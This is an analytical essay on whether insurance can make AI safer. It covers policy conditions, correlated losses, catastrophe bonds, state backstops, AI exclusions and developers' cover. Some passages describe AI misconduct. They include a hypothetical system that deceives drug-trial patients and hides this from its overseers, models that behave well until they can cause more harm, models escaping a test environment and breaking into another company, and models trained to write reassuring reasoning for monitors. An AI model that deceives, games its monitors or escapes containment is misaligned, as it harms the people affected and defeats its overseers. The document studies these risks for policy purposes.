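The most useful policy conditions may be those that don't require knowing which safeguards work. An insurer could require developers to keep their transcripts for several years, report break-ins and escapes within days, and let an outside evaluator examine the records. Each would have helped with the break-ins that Anthropic found late. After a few years, the insurer would also have some of the data that Schwarcz and Wolff say cyber insurers never collected. It would need to stop its lawyers from keeping that information out of the files. This would be easier under strict liability.

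Some policy conditions could do harm. For example, if an insurer penalised developers whenever a model's written reasoning contained something alarming, developers would have a reason to train their models to write more reassuring text. Monitors would then report fewer problems, and both the developer and the insurer would know less about the models' safety.

One advantage of conditions over premiums is that an insurer can tie them to events instead of dates. A premium set in January reflects the models a developer was using then, which it may have replaced by the summer. A policy could require the developer to repeat its tests whenever it starts using a more capable model, and could suspend cover for that model until an outside evaluator has seen the results.

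## Can correlated catastrophic AI losses be insured?

An insurer can impose safety conditions only on developers it is willing to cover. Whether it will cover everyday AI failures depends mostly on price. But some AI failures could cost more than any insurer can pay, or hit so many of an insurer's customers at once that spreading risk across them gives it no protection.

### What makes a risk insurable

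Insurers have long used checklists to decide whether they can cover a risk. The classic one, which Baruch Berliner published in 1982, has eight criteria. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense them to six and apply them to several AI risks. Two of their ratings differ sharply:

| Criterion | A chatbot gives false answers | A model that many firms use fails |
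|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Yes | Yes |
| Insurers can estimate their likelihood and size | Yes | Partly |
| Policyholders' losses are independent | Yes | No |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Yes | No |
| Both sides can accept the premium | Yes | No |
| Policyholders don't cause losses on purpose, or stop taking care | Yes | Yes |

If one airline's chatbot misstates a refund policy, the airline loses a modest sum, and other companies' chatbots probably won't make the same mistake that day. But if a model that thousands of companies rely on fails, they may all have a claim at once. Chatbot errors can also hit many companies together, because an update that makes a model more prone to false answers affects every chatbot built on it.

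The ratings also apply to businesses that use AI. It is harder to insure a frontier developer against a catastrophe that its own model causes. Leung and colleagues see little moral hazard among users because users don't control the model, but a developer does control its own model. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an insurer couldn't average out their losses even if those losses were independent. A policy limit does help, because it caps what the insurer pays for each developer.

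Trout points out that insurability is partly subjective, since one insurer may accept a risk that another refuses. The checklist is more useful for explaining why a risk is expensive to cover than for proving that nobody will cover it.

### Why pooling needs independent losses

Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a limit of $100 million. Each policyholder has a 1 percent chance a year of a loss that uses up the whole limit, so the insurer can expect claims of $100 million a year. How much claims vary around that average depends on how closely the losses are related. The usual measure is the standard deviation:

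SD = s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Here, s is the standard deviation for a single policy (about $10 million), n is the number of policies, and r is the correlation between any two of them. The correlation is 0 if losses are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together.

| | Expected claims | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent losses (r = 0) | $100 million | about $100 million |
| Slightly related losses (r = 0.1) | $100 million | about $330 million |
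| All 100 fail together (r = 1) | $100 million | about $1 billion |

The insurer has to be able to pay its claims in a bad year as well as an average one. The European standard is to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If losses are independent, $400 million is enough, because more than four of the 100 policyholders will have a loss in only about one year in 300. If all 100 fail together, the insurer has a 1 in 100 chance each year of owing $10 billion, so it needs the full amount.

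If investors want an 8 percent annual return on the money they put up, the insurer with independent losses has to charge each policyholder about $1.2 million, before other expenses. The insurer whose policyholders all fail together has to charge about $8.3 million each, even though none of them is more likely to have an accident.

A correlation as low as 0.1 can hide the risk of a disaster. For example, it could mean that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a shared fault that hits all 100 policyholders, whose losses are otherwise independent. The insurer would have a 90 percent chance of going a century without seeing the shared fault. It could meet the European standard while holding only $400 million, and would owe $10 billion if the fault occurred.

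When losses are correlated, selling more policies does little to make an insurer's total claims more predictable. With 10,000 independent policies, the standard deviation of total claims falls to about 10 percent of expected claims, but with a correlation of 0.1 between policies, it stays above 300 percent however many the insurer sells.

### How one fault reaches many policyholders

Businesses that use AI mostly depend on the same few suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80 percent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). A developer can also change a model's behaviour for all its users at once. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because the model had started flattering users and reinforcing their delusions.

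Suppose 40 of the 100 policyholders use one provider's model and the other 60 are split between two rivals. A fault at the largest provider could then cost the insurer up to $4 billion instead of $10 billion. The insurer could reduce this loss further by covering more customers of the smaller providers, or by requiring policyholders to have a backup provider. Trout and colleagues report that most companies that build AI applications already keep a second provider ready.

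A second provider doesn't help if the same attack works on every model. Researchers have demonstrated jailbreaks that work on several developers' models, and malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to the next. Many agents use the same protocol to connect to other software, so a flaw in the protocol could expose them all. None of these attacks has yet caused a major loss, partly because developers rebuild much of their software every few months, so old flaws don't last.

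A court ruling can also cause correlated losses. If an appeals court decided that companies are liable for whatever their AI agents do, thousands of policyholders could face claims over what their agents had already done. Trout and colleagues say unexpected changes in legal doctrine were part of the reason commercial liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s.

Insurers do cover hurricanes, which also strike many policyholders together, but Leung and colleagues note that a storm has a name, a date and a measurable strength, which makes it easier to write a contract about. An insurer can also balance hurricanes in Florida against earthquakes in Japan, whereas the same AI model may be running in both places, so one failure could cause losses in both.

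### What catastrophe cover might cost

In late 2025, Trout estimated that a few large insurers might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He didn't expect much more than $500 million to be available. This evidence is thin because the figures come from private conversations with insurers, not from policies sold, and prices mentioned in conversation aren't binding.

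If the figures are roughly right, an AI developer would pay $30 million to $50 million for $500 million of cover, or 6 to 10 percent of the limit, which is very expensive compared with other insurance. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, and insurance for technology companies' professional mistakes costs 0.3 to 3 percent. An American nuclear site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of liability cover, or 0.2 percent.

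Insurers can charge these prices without expecting a catastrophe every decade or two. In the example of 100 policies that fail together, a 1 percent risk led to a premium of 8.3 percent because the insurer had to hold the whole limit in reserve. An insurer with a single AI developer as its customer would be in the same position. Insurers also charge extra when they don't know how large a risk is, so the price is a poor measure of how dangerous they think AI is.

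Trout wants the law to require each developer to carry a minimum of about $2 billion of cover, which would cost $120 million to $200 million a year at the same rates. He thinks the major developers could afford high premiums, so the harder problem is finding anyone to sell the cover.

Trout and colleagues put the limit for private insurers much higher, at about $50 billion for a single catastrophe. The two figures are compatible because the lower one is for a single developer's policy, while $50 billion is the total cost of an event that affects many companies. The $50 billion limit is rough, and insurers often pay for only a small part of such an event. The CrowdStrike outage in 2024 cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, and insurers paid at most about $1.5 billion worldwide.

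### What happened with terrorism and pandemics

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers included terrorism cover at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Afterwards they excluded it or charged far more. The price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Many bank loans required borrowers to carry insurance they could no longer get, which halted large construction projects and grounded aircraft.

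Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in today's money. Lost lives and property made up a little over a third of that. They attribute most of the rest to fear, and some of it to insurers pulling back coverage. They worry that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could likewise cost the economy trillions if companies suddenly couldn't insure their use of AI.

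The coronavirus pandemic hurt insurers that covered businesses for lost income much more than it hurt life insurers, which had modelled pandemics in advance. European rules also made life insurers hold capital for a pandemic, and it probably helped that the disease killed mostly older people, who tend to have less life insurance.

This contrast is the best evidence for Trout's claim that insurers price the risks they recognise competently and fail "ruinously" on those they don't. But the claim has some weaknesses:

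- It is easy to sort risks into recognised and unrecognised after the losses. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001, and what they missed was how large an attack could be.
- Insurers often avoid losses on a recognised risk by refusing to cover most of it. Nuclear insurers stop paying at $500 million, and cyber insurers exclude or cap many of the worst cases. Once American insurers recognised the danger of large terrorist attacks, many of them stopped selling the cover.
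- "Ruinously" is too strong. Insurers paid out $32.5 billion after September 11, and the industry survived.

Recognised risks probably rarely ruin insurers, because insurers either price them or exclude them. Catastrophic AI risk is now recognised in broad outline, since developers themselves publish reports on it. Insurers are therefore more likely to exclude it than to be surprised by it. Unexpected losses are more likely to come through ordinary policies that don't mention AI, much as pandemic losses came through ordinary policies.

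### How the American terrorism backstop works

In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act to bring insurers back to the terrorism market. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers. After an attack, each insurer pays a deductible based on the premiums it collects. If the attack is large enough, the government pays most of the remaining losses (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026).

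Suppose an insurer has a deductible of $200 million, the government pays 80 percent of claims above that, and an attack leads to $2 billion of claims. The insurer pays $560 million and the government pays $1.44 billion. When the industry's total losses are below a set level, the Treasury has to recover much or all of what it paid through surcharges on later commercial premiums.

Trout and colleagues call this promise a subsidy because insurers don't pay for it in advance, and they cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. An AI backstop on the same terms would do even less for safety. Developers can do much more to prevent an AI catastrophe than building owners can do to stop a terrorist attack, so it matters more that developers pay for the risk.

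The backstop helped revive the market, according to Carpenter and colleagues. Private investors have been slower to take on the risk without it. The first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States appeared only in 2026 (Evans 2026, *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond*). It gave the insurer AXA XL $67.5 million of protection.

Carpenter and colleagues are more interested in what the government learns from the program. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Another modelled attack, on nuclear power plants, caused more than $240 billion of losses. The whole program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar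 exercise for AI.

The exercise would be cheap enough to be worth trying, and it would make insurers think about AI disasters before they happen. However, insurers estimate only the claims they would have to pay, which leaves out losses their policies exclude. If most policies excluded AI losses, the estimates could be low even for a terrible disaster. The Treasury could fix this by also asking insurers what the disaster would cost if they covered it.

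### A scheme with three layers

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of protection for frontier AI. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would pay for recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure rare disasters. The nuclear industry's insurance is also layered, but the layer its operators share pays for very large accidents, while Stetler's pool would pay for smaller ones.

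That difference matters because private insurers already cover small, frequent losses well, and the shortage is in cover for large ones. Suppose the law required each developer to buy $500 million of insurance, roughly where Trout expects supply to run short, and the government covered everything above that. If a developer caused a $20 billion disaster, its insurer would pay 2.5 percent and the public would pay the rest. The insurer would have no financial reason to care whether the disaster cost $1 billion or $20 billion.

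If the five largest developers also promised to share the next $10 billion, as reactor operators do, they would owe $2 billion each and the public would pay $9.5 billion. Each developer would then have a strong reason to check on the other four. Some might be unable to pay, though, and all five would probably be in trouble just after a disaster that turned the public against AI.

### Catastrophe bonds

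Investors could take on some of the risk instead. With a catastrophe bond, they put money into a special company that holds it safely, usually for a few years. The insured party pays them high interest, called the coupon. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions, the money goes towards the losses and the investors don't get it back. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

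Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds. Daniel Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk. They guess that investors would expect to lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. Because the risk is so uncertain, investors would want a further four to six times that amount, which makes the coupon 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover in total.

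This is a small sum for a catastrophe, at $70 million to $100 million per developer. It is also expensive, with a coupon above the 6 to 10 percent that Trout heard from insurers. Reti and Weil hope the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but $5 billion would cover only a quarter of a $20 billion disaster.

They also want the bonds to reward safety. An independent index would rate each developer's safeguards, and a developer with a better rating would pay a lower coupon. If the coupon on a $100 million bond fell from 14 to 10 percent, the developer would save $4 million a year. That might pay for an extra audit but is unlikely to persuade a developer to delay a model. The index would also need someone who can judge how safe each developer is, and METR's reviews show how hard that is even with good access.

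The conditions for paying out are another problem. Reti and Weil consider three kinds:

- The bond could pay when a court awards damages. This would be accurate, but victims might wait years for the money.
- It could pay when something measurable happens, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. This would be quick, but somebody would have to choose a measurement that reliably indicates a catastrophe.
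- It could pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total. Nobody would have to prove which developer was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of careless ones.

Leung and colleagues think nobody has issued such a bond mainly because there is no agreed trigger. For example, an hour-long outage at a provider might cost policyholders far more than one that lasts for days.

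Catastrophe bonds attract many investors because hurricanes don't usually cause stock market crashes. AI bonds would lack this advantage, since an AI disaster would probably hurt technology shares, and investors would lose on their bonds and shares at once. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against technology shares, which might work for hedge funds but adds to the cost.

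The market for comparable bonds is still small. Trout and colleagues say these bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, reports that in the first eight months of 2026 nobody issued a cyber catastrophe bond of the kind sold widely to institutional investors. Willard (2026), in *Interconnected systemic risks highlight need to expand ILS capacity*, reports that a joint analysis by the London School of Economics and Swiss Re's research institute called for more investment of this type, partly because of AI. Swiss Re is a reinsurer that also manages such investments for clients.

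Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale would be useful, because it would suggest that AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators had assumed. But a sale might fail only because investors couldn't tell how dangerous AI is.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments usually pay for disasters that no one else can afford. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that they should therefore charge for the risk beforehand. Developers would pay a mandatory fee for each training run above a certain size, and in return the government would cover the uninsurable losses. Trout would base the fee on experts' estimates of the danger from such a run. If they put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million.

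The experts would include the developers, who know the most but want low fees. Trout would encourage honesty with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate, predicts what the others will say, and earns a bonus if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predict that 20 percent of the group will put the chance of some disaster above 1 in 1,000, and 30 percent do, that 30 percent earn the bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so an expert who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too.

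A developer could still gain more from a lower fee than from the bonus. Trout suggests paying much larger bonuses, or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. He would also have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. But a developer whose answers affect only its rivals' fees has a reason to exaggerate the risk.

A bigger weakness is that two developers that trained equally large models would pay the same fee even if one had much better safeguards. Trout recommends basing the fee on the amount of computation in a training run, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Yet he criticises the fees that the government used to charge reactor operators because they depended only on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. To make the fee reflect safeguards, the survey would have to ask about each developer separately, which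 would bring back the problem of judging them.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a formula that rewards projects with several backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer alone gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that helps the whole industry, but it also rewards developers that agree to back one another's projects, which a handful of companies could easily do.

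Trout acknowledges that both methods need more testing. That would be hard at this scale, because nobody would find out whether the experts' estimates of a 1 in 10,000 risk were right.

### Making near misses expensive

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that developers pay for more than the harm an accident causes. In its hypothetical example, an AI system has to recruit patients for a risky drug trial. It deceives people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug does $100,000 of damage to each of 100 patients, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so the court awards another $2 billion in punitive damages.

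Suppose the developer puts the chance of such an accident at 1 percent a year, and a $5 million safeguard would halve it. With ordinary damages, the safeguard would save an expected $50,000 a year, so the developer wouldn't buy it. With punitive damages, it would save about $10 million a year.

American courts would have to change their approach to allow this. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to make them many times larger than the harm. Here they would be 200 times larger. Weil thinks state courts or legislators could change these rules. Some states, including California and New York, also don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so an insurer there would have little financial reason to prevent near misses.

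Trout objects that courts would estimate the risk inconsistently, and that developers might decide good lawyers are a better investment than safety. On the general worry about estimates, Weil replies that regulators have to guess at the same risks, and earlier, before they have seen an AI system fail. That is a fair point, but a jury's wrong guess could bankrupt a company. The threat of a $2 billion bill would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses.

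The proposal depends most on how often near misses happen. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares a world with 1,000 "warning shots" for every catastrophe to one with only 10. To charge developers for a $1 trillion catastrophe, courts would have to add $1 billion to the damages for each warning shot in the first world and $100 billion in the second. Few developers could pay $100 billion, so the threat would deter them much less.

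Nobody knows which world is closer to the truth. As Weil points out, a model that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to do much more harm. If so, the most dangerous models would show the fewest warning signs. Punitive damages look more promising for misuse, where criminals would probably attempt many small attacks before one caused a catastrophe.

### Losses that nobody could pay for

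None of these schemes can compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. Weil notes that nobody could sue, and Trout adds that governments couldn't pay either. A scheme can help only by making the disaster less likely. Trout and colleagues suggest that insuring against smaller disasters might do this, since some of the same failures could cause both. An insurer that pays when an AI agent escapes and damages a company's network has reason to demand better containment, which might also stop a more dangerous agent.

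In theory, the government could include the risk of extinction in Trout's fee. At $6 million per life, the figure Heal and Kunreuther used for a reactor accident, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $48 quadrillion. A training run with a one in a million chance of causing those deaths would carry a fee of $48 billion, which would stop almost any developer. If the chance were one in a billion, the fee would be $48 million, which a large developer could easily afford. Experts have no reliable way to tell whether a run's risk is one in a million or one in a billion.

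Rules that set out what a developer must show before training or releasing a model would address this risk more directly. Weil generally prefers liability to such rules, but accepts that governments may need to consider approving models in advance if warning shots turn out to be rare.

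## What insurers now cover, exclude and require for AI

American insurers have been free to decide how to handle AI, so the policies they sold in 2026 are a fair test of whether they will act as safety regulators without outside pressure. Most of those policies are for businesses that use AI, such as a clinic with a chatbot or a bank that uses a model to screen mortgage applications. Frontier developers can buy some cover, but far less than a catastrophe would cost.

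### AI exclusions

An American business usually carries general liability insurance, which pays when it injures someone or damages their property. Many also carry professional liability insurance (often called errors and omissions), which pays for mistakes in their work. Insurers often take their general liability wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. ISO wrote three exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's descriptions of them:

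- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. Personal and advertising injury includes wrongs such as defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for a firm's products and completed work.

More than 60 insurers had filed to exclude AI by the summer, most of them with ISO's wording, according to the Washington think tank CSIS. They included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. State regulators approved most of these requests, but approval only lets an insurer use an exclusion. AIG obtained approval and said it had no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.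 By November, Lucas (2026) was warning brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. CSIS points out that no institution, including the US Treasury, has a national picture of what businesses can and can't insure.

W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote its own, much broader exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a delivery driver knocks down a cyclist, and the cyclist's lawyer mentions that an AI system planned the driver's route. The insurer could refuse to pay even if the route had nothing to do with the accident. Lawyers who want the insurer to pay would therefore have reason to leave AI out of their lawsuits, which would make it even harder for insurers to learn how often AI causes harm.

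CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that matches 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate policy. It lists 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and 13 as available. This exaggerates the gap, because no business needs all eight policies to cover the same loss. If exactly one kind of policy fully covered each risk, the table would still list 98 combinations as excluded. A more serious problem is that some risks are excluded from all eight policies, and ISO's forms remove some of the remaining cover. For example, the table shows general liability policies still covering injuries from faulty AI, but CG 40 47 removes that cover.

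### Policies that don't mention AI

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still have to pay when AI causes a loss. Insurers call this silent cover. CSIS reports that most corporate policies use wording from before generative AI and that insurers generally accept that it covers AI. It also cites a July 2026 report by 37 authors from AIUC, the broker Aon, the insurers QBE and Generali, and other organisations, which estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. (AIUC sells the alternative.)

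An insurer with silent cover has money at stake but usually does nothing to reduce the risk, because it hasn't asked its customers how they use AI. A mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London market found that insurers collected little information about customers' AI use. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re found in February 2026 that general liability insurers weren't modelling or pricing AI risks.

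Policies that don't mention AI can also lead to disputes. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that claims could lead to arguments over cyber, professional and third-party cover. Such arguments could follow incidents like one that July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with their safeguards off. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to settle who should pay. A review of the incident, with contributions from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised companies to check how their own policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, a policy might not cover damage by a company's own AI agent.

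Courts don't always rule that silent policies cover a claim. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction. A company that assumes its old policies cover AI may discover that they don't only after the harm, when it is too late to buy other cover or take more precautions.

### Cover on sale for AI failures

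Some insurers do cover AI failures by name. CSIS describes these products, among others:

| Seller | What the policy pays for | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed level | Insurer and customer agree on a measure of accuracy or errors |
| Armilla AI | False answers, poor performance, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
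| Testudo (since January 2026) | Lawsuits over generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large companies |
| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million; the customer must be certified |
| AXA XL (since October 2024) | Tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |

What triggers a payout affects which kind of safety the insurer cares about. Suppose a lender and Munich Re agree that a mortgage-screening tool should make mistakes in no more than 3 percent of cases, and it makes them in 5 percent. Munich Re pays without a court deciding who was at fault, so it can avoid paying only if the tool meets the agreed error rate. Munich Re does insure a mortgage-screening tool, which it has evaluated.

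Testudo's policy pays when someone sues during the policy period, which insurers call a claims-made trigger. If a chatbot gives bad advice in 2026 and the customer sues in 2028, the 2028 policy covers the claim. An insurer that becomes worried about a company's chatbot in 2027 can refuse to renew and avoid the claim. This trigger makes the risk easier to insure, but it also lets an insurer leave when it could instead help fix the problem.

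AXA XL's product doesn't cover businesses that merely use a service such as ChatGPT, although they probably need help most. An insurer can ask a company that controls its own model how it trained and tested the model, but a small business that rents one from OpenAI can't answer those questions. Other insurers are less restrictive. CFC wrote AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026, and before covering customers, Beazley's underwriters ask them structured questions about how they manage AI.

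Limits of $25 million to $50 million would be plenty for most chatbot mistakes. Air Canada owed a customer only 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed him. But the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for $110 million over false statements in AI-generated search results, and even a $50 million policy would pay less than half of that amount.

CSIS argues that insurers can't estimate an average AI loss when the examples range from Air Canada's payment to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes all of its examples to systems that confidently produce false content, which exaggerates the difficulty. Anthropic's settlement was over books it had copied, and another example, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a deepfake fraud. Insurers would price those risks separately. Losses from chatbot errors alone vary widely, but car insurers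 also cover everything from dented bumpers to lifelong injuries.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC is the clearest example of an insurer setting safety rules for AI without being legally required to. It requires customers to be certified against its own standard, AIUC-1, which covers the safety and reliability of AI agents. Outside evaluators test the agents every three months, so AIUC should learn of a harmful model update within that time. A cyber insurer that relies on an annual questionnaire might not learn of it for a year. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

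The scheme's effect depends on what happens when a customer fails the tests. CSIS describes the tests but not the penalty. AIUC could cancel the policy, suspend cover for the failing agent, raise the premium or give the customer time to fix the problem. Cancelling would be the strongest threat, but AIUC would lose a customer, and a start-up trying to build a market has reason to be lenient. It also has some reason to be strict, because expensive early claims could drive away whoever backs its policies.

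CSIS offers no evidence that AIUC-1 has changed how any company builds or runs its agents. ElevenLabs' decision to sign up shows that a company will accept testing in return for insurance, but companies that volunteer may already be the careful ones, as with the German butchers who earned rebates for safety measures. The quarterly tests could eventually provide better evidence. If testers planted 100 malicious instructions each time and an agent followed 12 in the first test and 3 in the fourth, the agent would probably have become safer. To show that the insurance caused the improvement, AIUC would also need results from similar uninsured companies, since newer models might have reduced the number for everyone.

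### Do exclusions make businesses more careful?

Clara Riedenstein argued in Tech Policy Press in December 2025 that insurers might make AI safer by refusing to cover it. Businesses that pay for their own AI failures would want safer systems and would reward vendors that supply them. Riedenstein pointed to consultants who were already advising companies to keep records of what their AI systems do and to leave important decisions to people.

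Excluding AI losses from coverage can make some businesses more careful, the reverse of moral hazard. Suppose a clinic's policy excludes AI losses, and its chatbot has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $2 million loss. A nurse could halve that chance by checking the chatbot's answers, at a cost of $15,000 a year. If the clinic can pay for the loss, hiring the nurse reduces its expected loss by $20,000 a year, so it has reason to hire one. But a clinic with assets of only $100,000 is judgment-proof, because it can't lose more than it has. The nurse reduces its expected loss by only $1,000, so it doesn't hire one, and its patients get neither the extra safety nor full compensation if they are harmed.

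Riedenstein's evidence is also thin, because advice from consultants doesn't show that companies followed it. The article cites cyber insurance as a precedent, since nervous insurers helped make multi-factor authentication standard. But they did so largely by requiring it of the companies they covered, so the precedent is a better argument for covering AI with conditions than for refusing to cover it.

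*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that insurers require risk assessments, testing, monitoring and incident response plans, drawing on existing guidance such as the US government's voluntary AI risk framework. It also cites the insurers that guaranteed complex mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis without understanding them. That is a good reason to ask questions before covering AI, but an equally good reason not to cover it until someone can answer them. The essay assumes that cyber insurers' requirements improved security for everyone, which Schwarcz and Wolff dispute.

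CSIS expects exclusions to slow the use of AI more than they improve it. Its main example is from 2012, when Western sanctions cut off the insurance that oil tankers need to enter most major ports, and Iran's oil exports plummeted. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a business can usually still use a chatbot without insurance. It might lose customers who insist that their suppliers be insured, a demand CSIS says is routine. Riedenstein also expects exclusions to slow adoption for a while, and quotes Kai Zenner, a European parliamentary aide who worries that small European firms would suffer most.

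Insurers have begun to act as regulators of businesses that use AI, but only a few specialists set conditions, and they insure modest sums. Abraham and Sharkey predict that the market will grow as cyber insurance did, which looks reasonable because CFC and AIUC started selling AI cover without government help. It is still unknown whether these insurers will make their customers safer.

### What frontier developers have disclosed

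The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the policy, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which brokered the policy, said insurers didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that build frontier models.

A year later, in October 2026, Anthropic said something similar in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its current policies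 "may not provide sufficient coverage". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported in Fortune that Anthropic also said advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Companies list many unlikely dangers in these filings, partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding one. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. They are better evidence of how much insurance is available, because Anthropic buys it and has presumably found out.

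Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance had already failed to fully cover a more ordinary loss, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. OpenAI's entire $300 million of coverage would have paid for only a fifth of that amount. Sellers also reported that Anthropic had disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance and indemnities (promises to pay for someone else's losses) with no upper limit.

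Developers usually limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS says Anthropic's are comparable. A hospital that pays $200,000 a year could recover no more than that if the model's mistake led to a $5 million lawsuit. Both companies make an exception for intellectual property, and promise to protect customers who are sued over the models' output on those grounds. If Anthropic's unlimited indemnities include that promise, one copyright ruling could lead many of its customers to file claims at once.

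According to CSIS, both companies have reportedly explored setting up captives, and Anthropic was considering using investors' money for future settlements.

An insurer with so little at stake would have trouble persuading a developer to slow down. Suppose Anthropic had a $300 million policy, and a month of extra testing would cut the yearly chance of a loss that used up the whole policy from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The insurer would expect to save $1.5 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month, so losing just 0.06 percent of one month's revenue to the delay would cost it more than the insurer saved. Anthropic warned investors that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position.

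Insurers that don't cover an AI developer also struggle to assess what its most capable models can do. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers were pricing "uncertainty rather than risk" because of restricted releases, such as that of Claude Mythos Preview, and benchmarks that models had largely solved. A developer could show its own insurer more, but the companies that insure everyone else against AI-assisted hacking don't have that access.

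There is little evidence that insurers are acting on their own initiative as safety regulators for frontier developers' catastrophic risks. They have sold some cover, but there is no public evidence that they have required a developer to test, delay or change a model.

### CSIS's four proposals

A CSIS paper by Gregory Allen describes insurers as regulating by withdrawal, meaning that they influence how businesses use AI by refusing to cover it instead of setting conditions for coverage. Allen thinks governments could change this by making AI risks easier to see and price. The nonprofit Fathom funded the research and developed the idea behind one of the paper's proposals, licensed verifiers.

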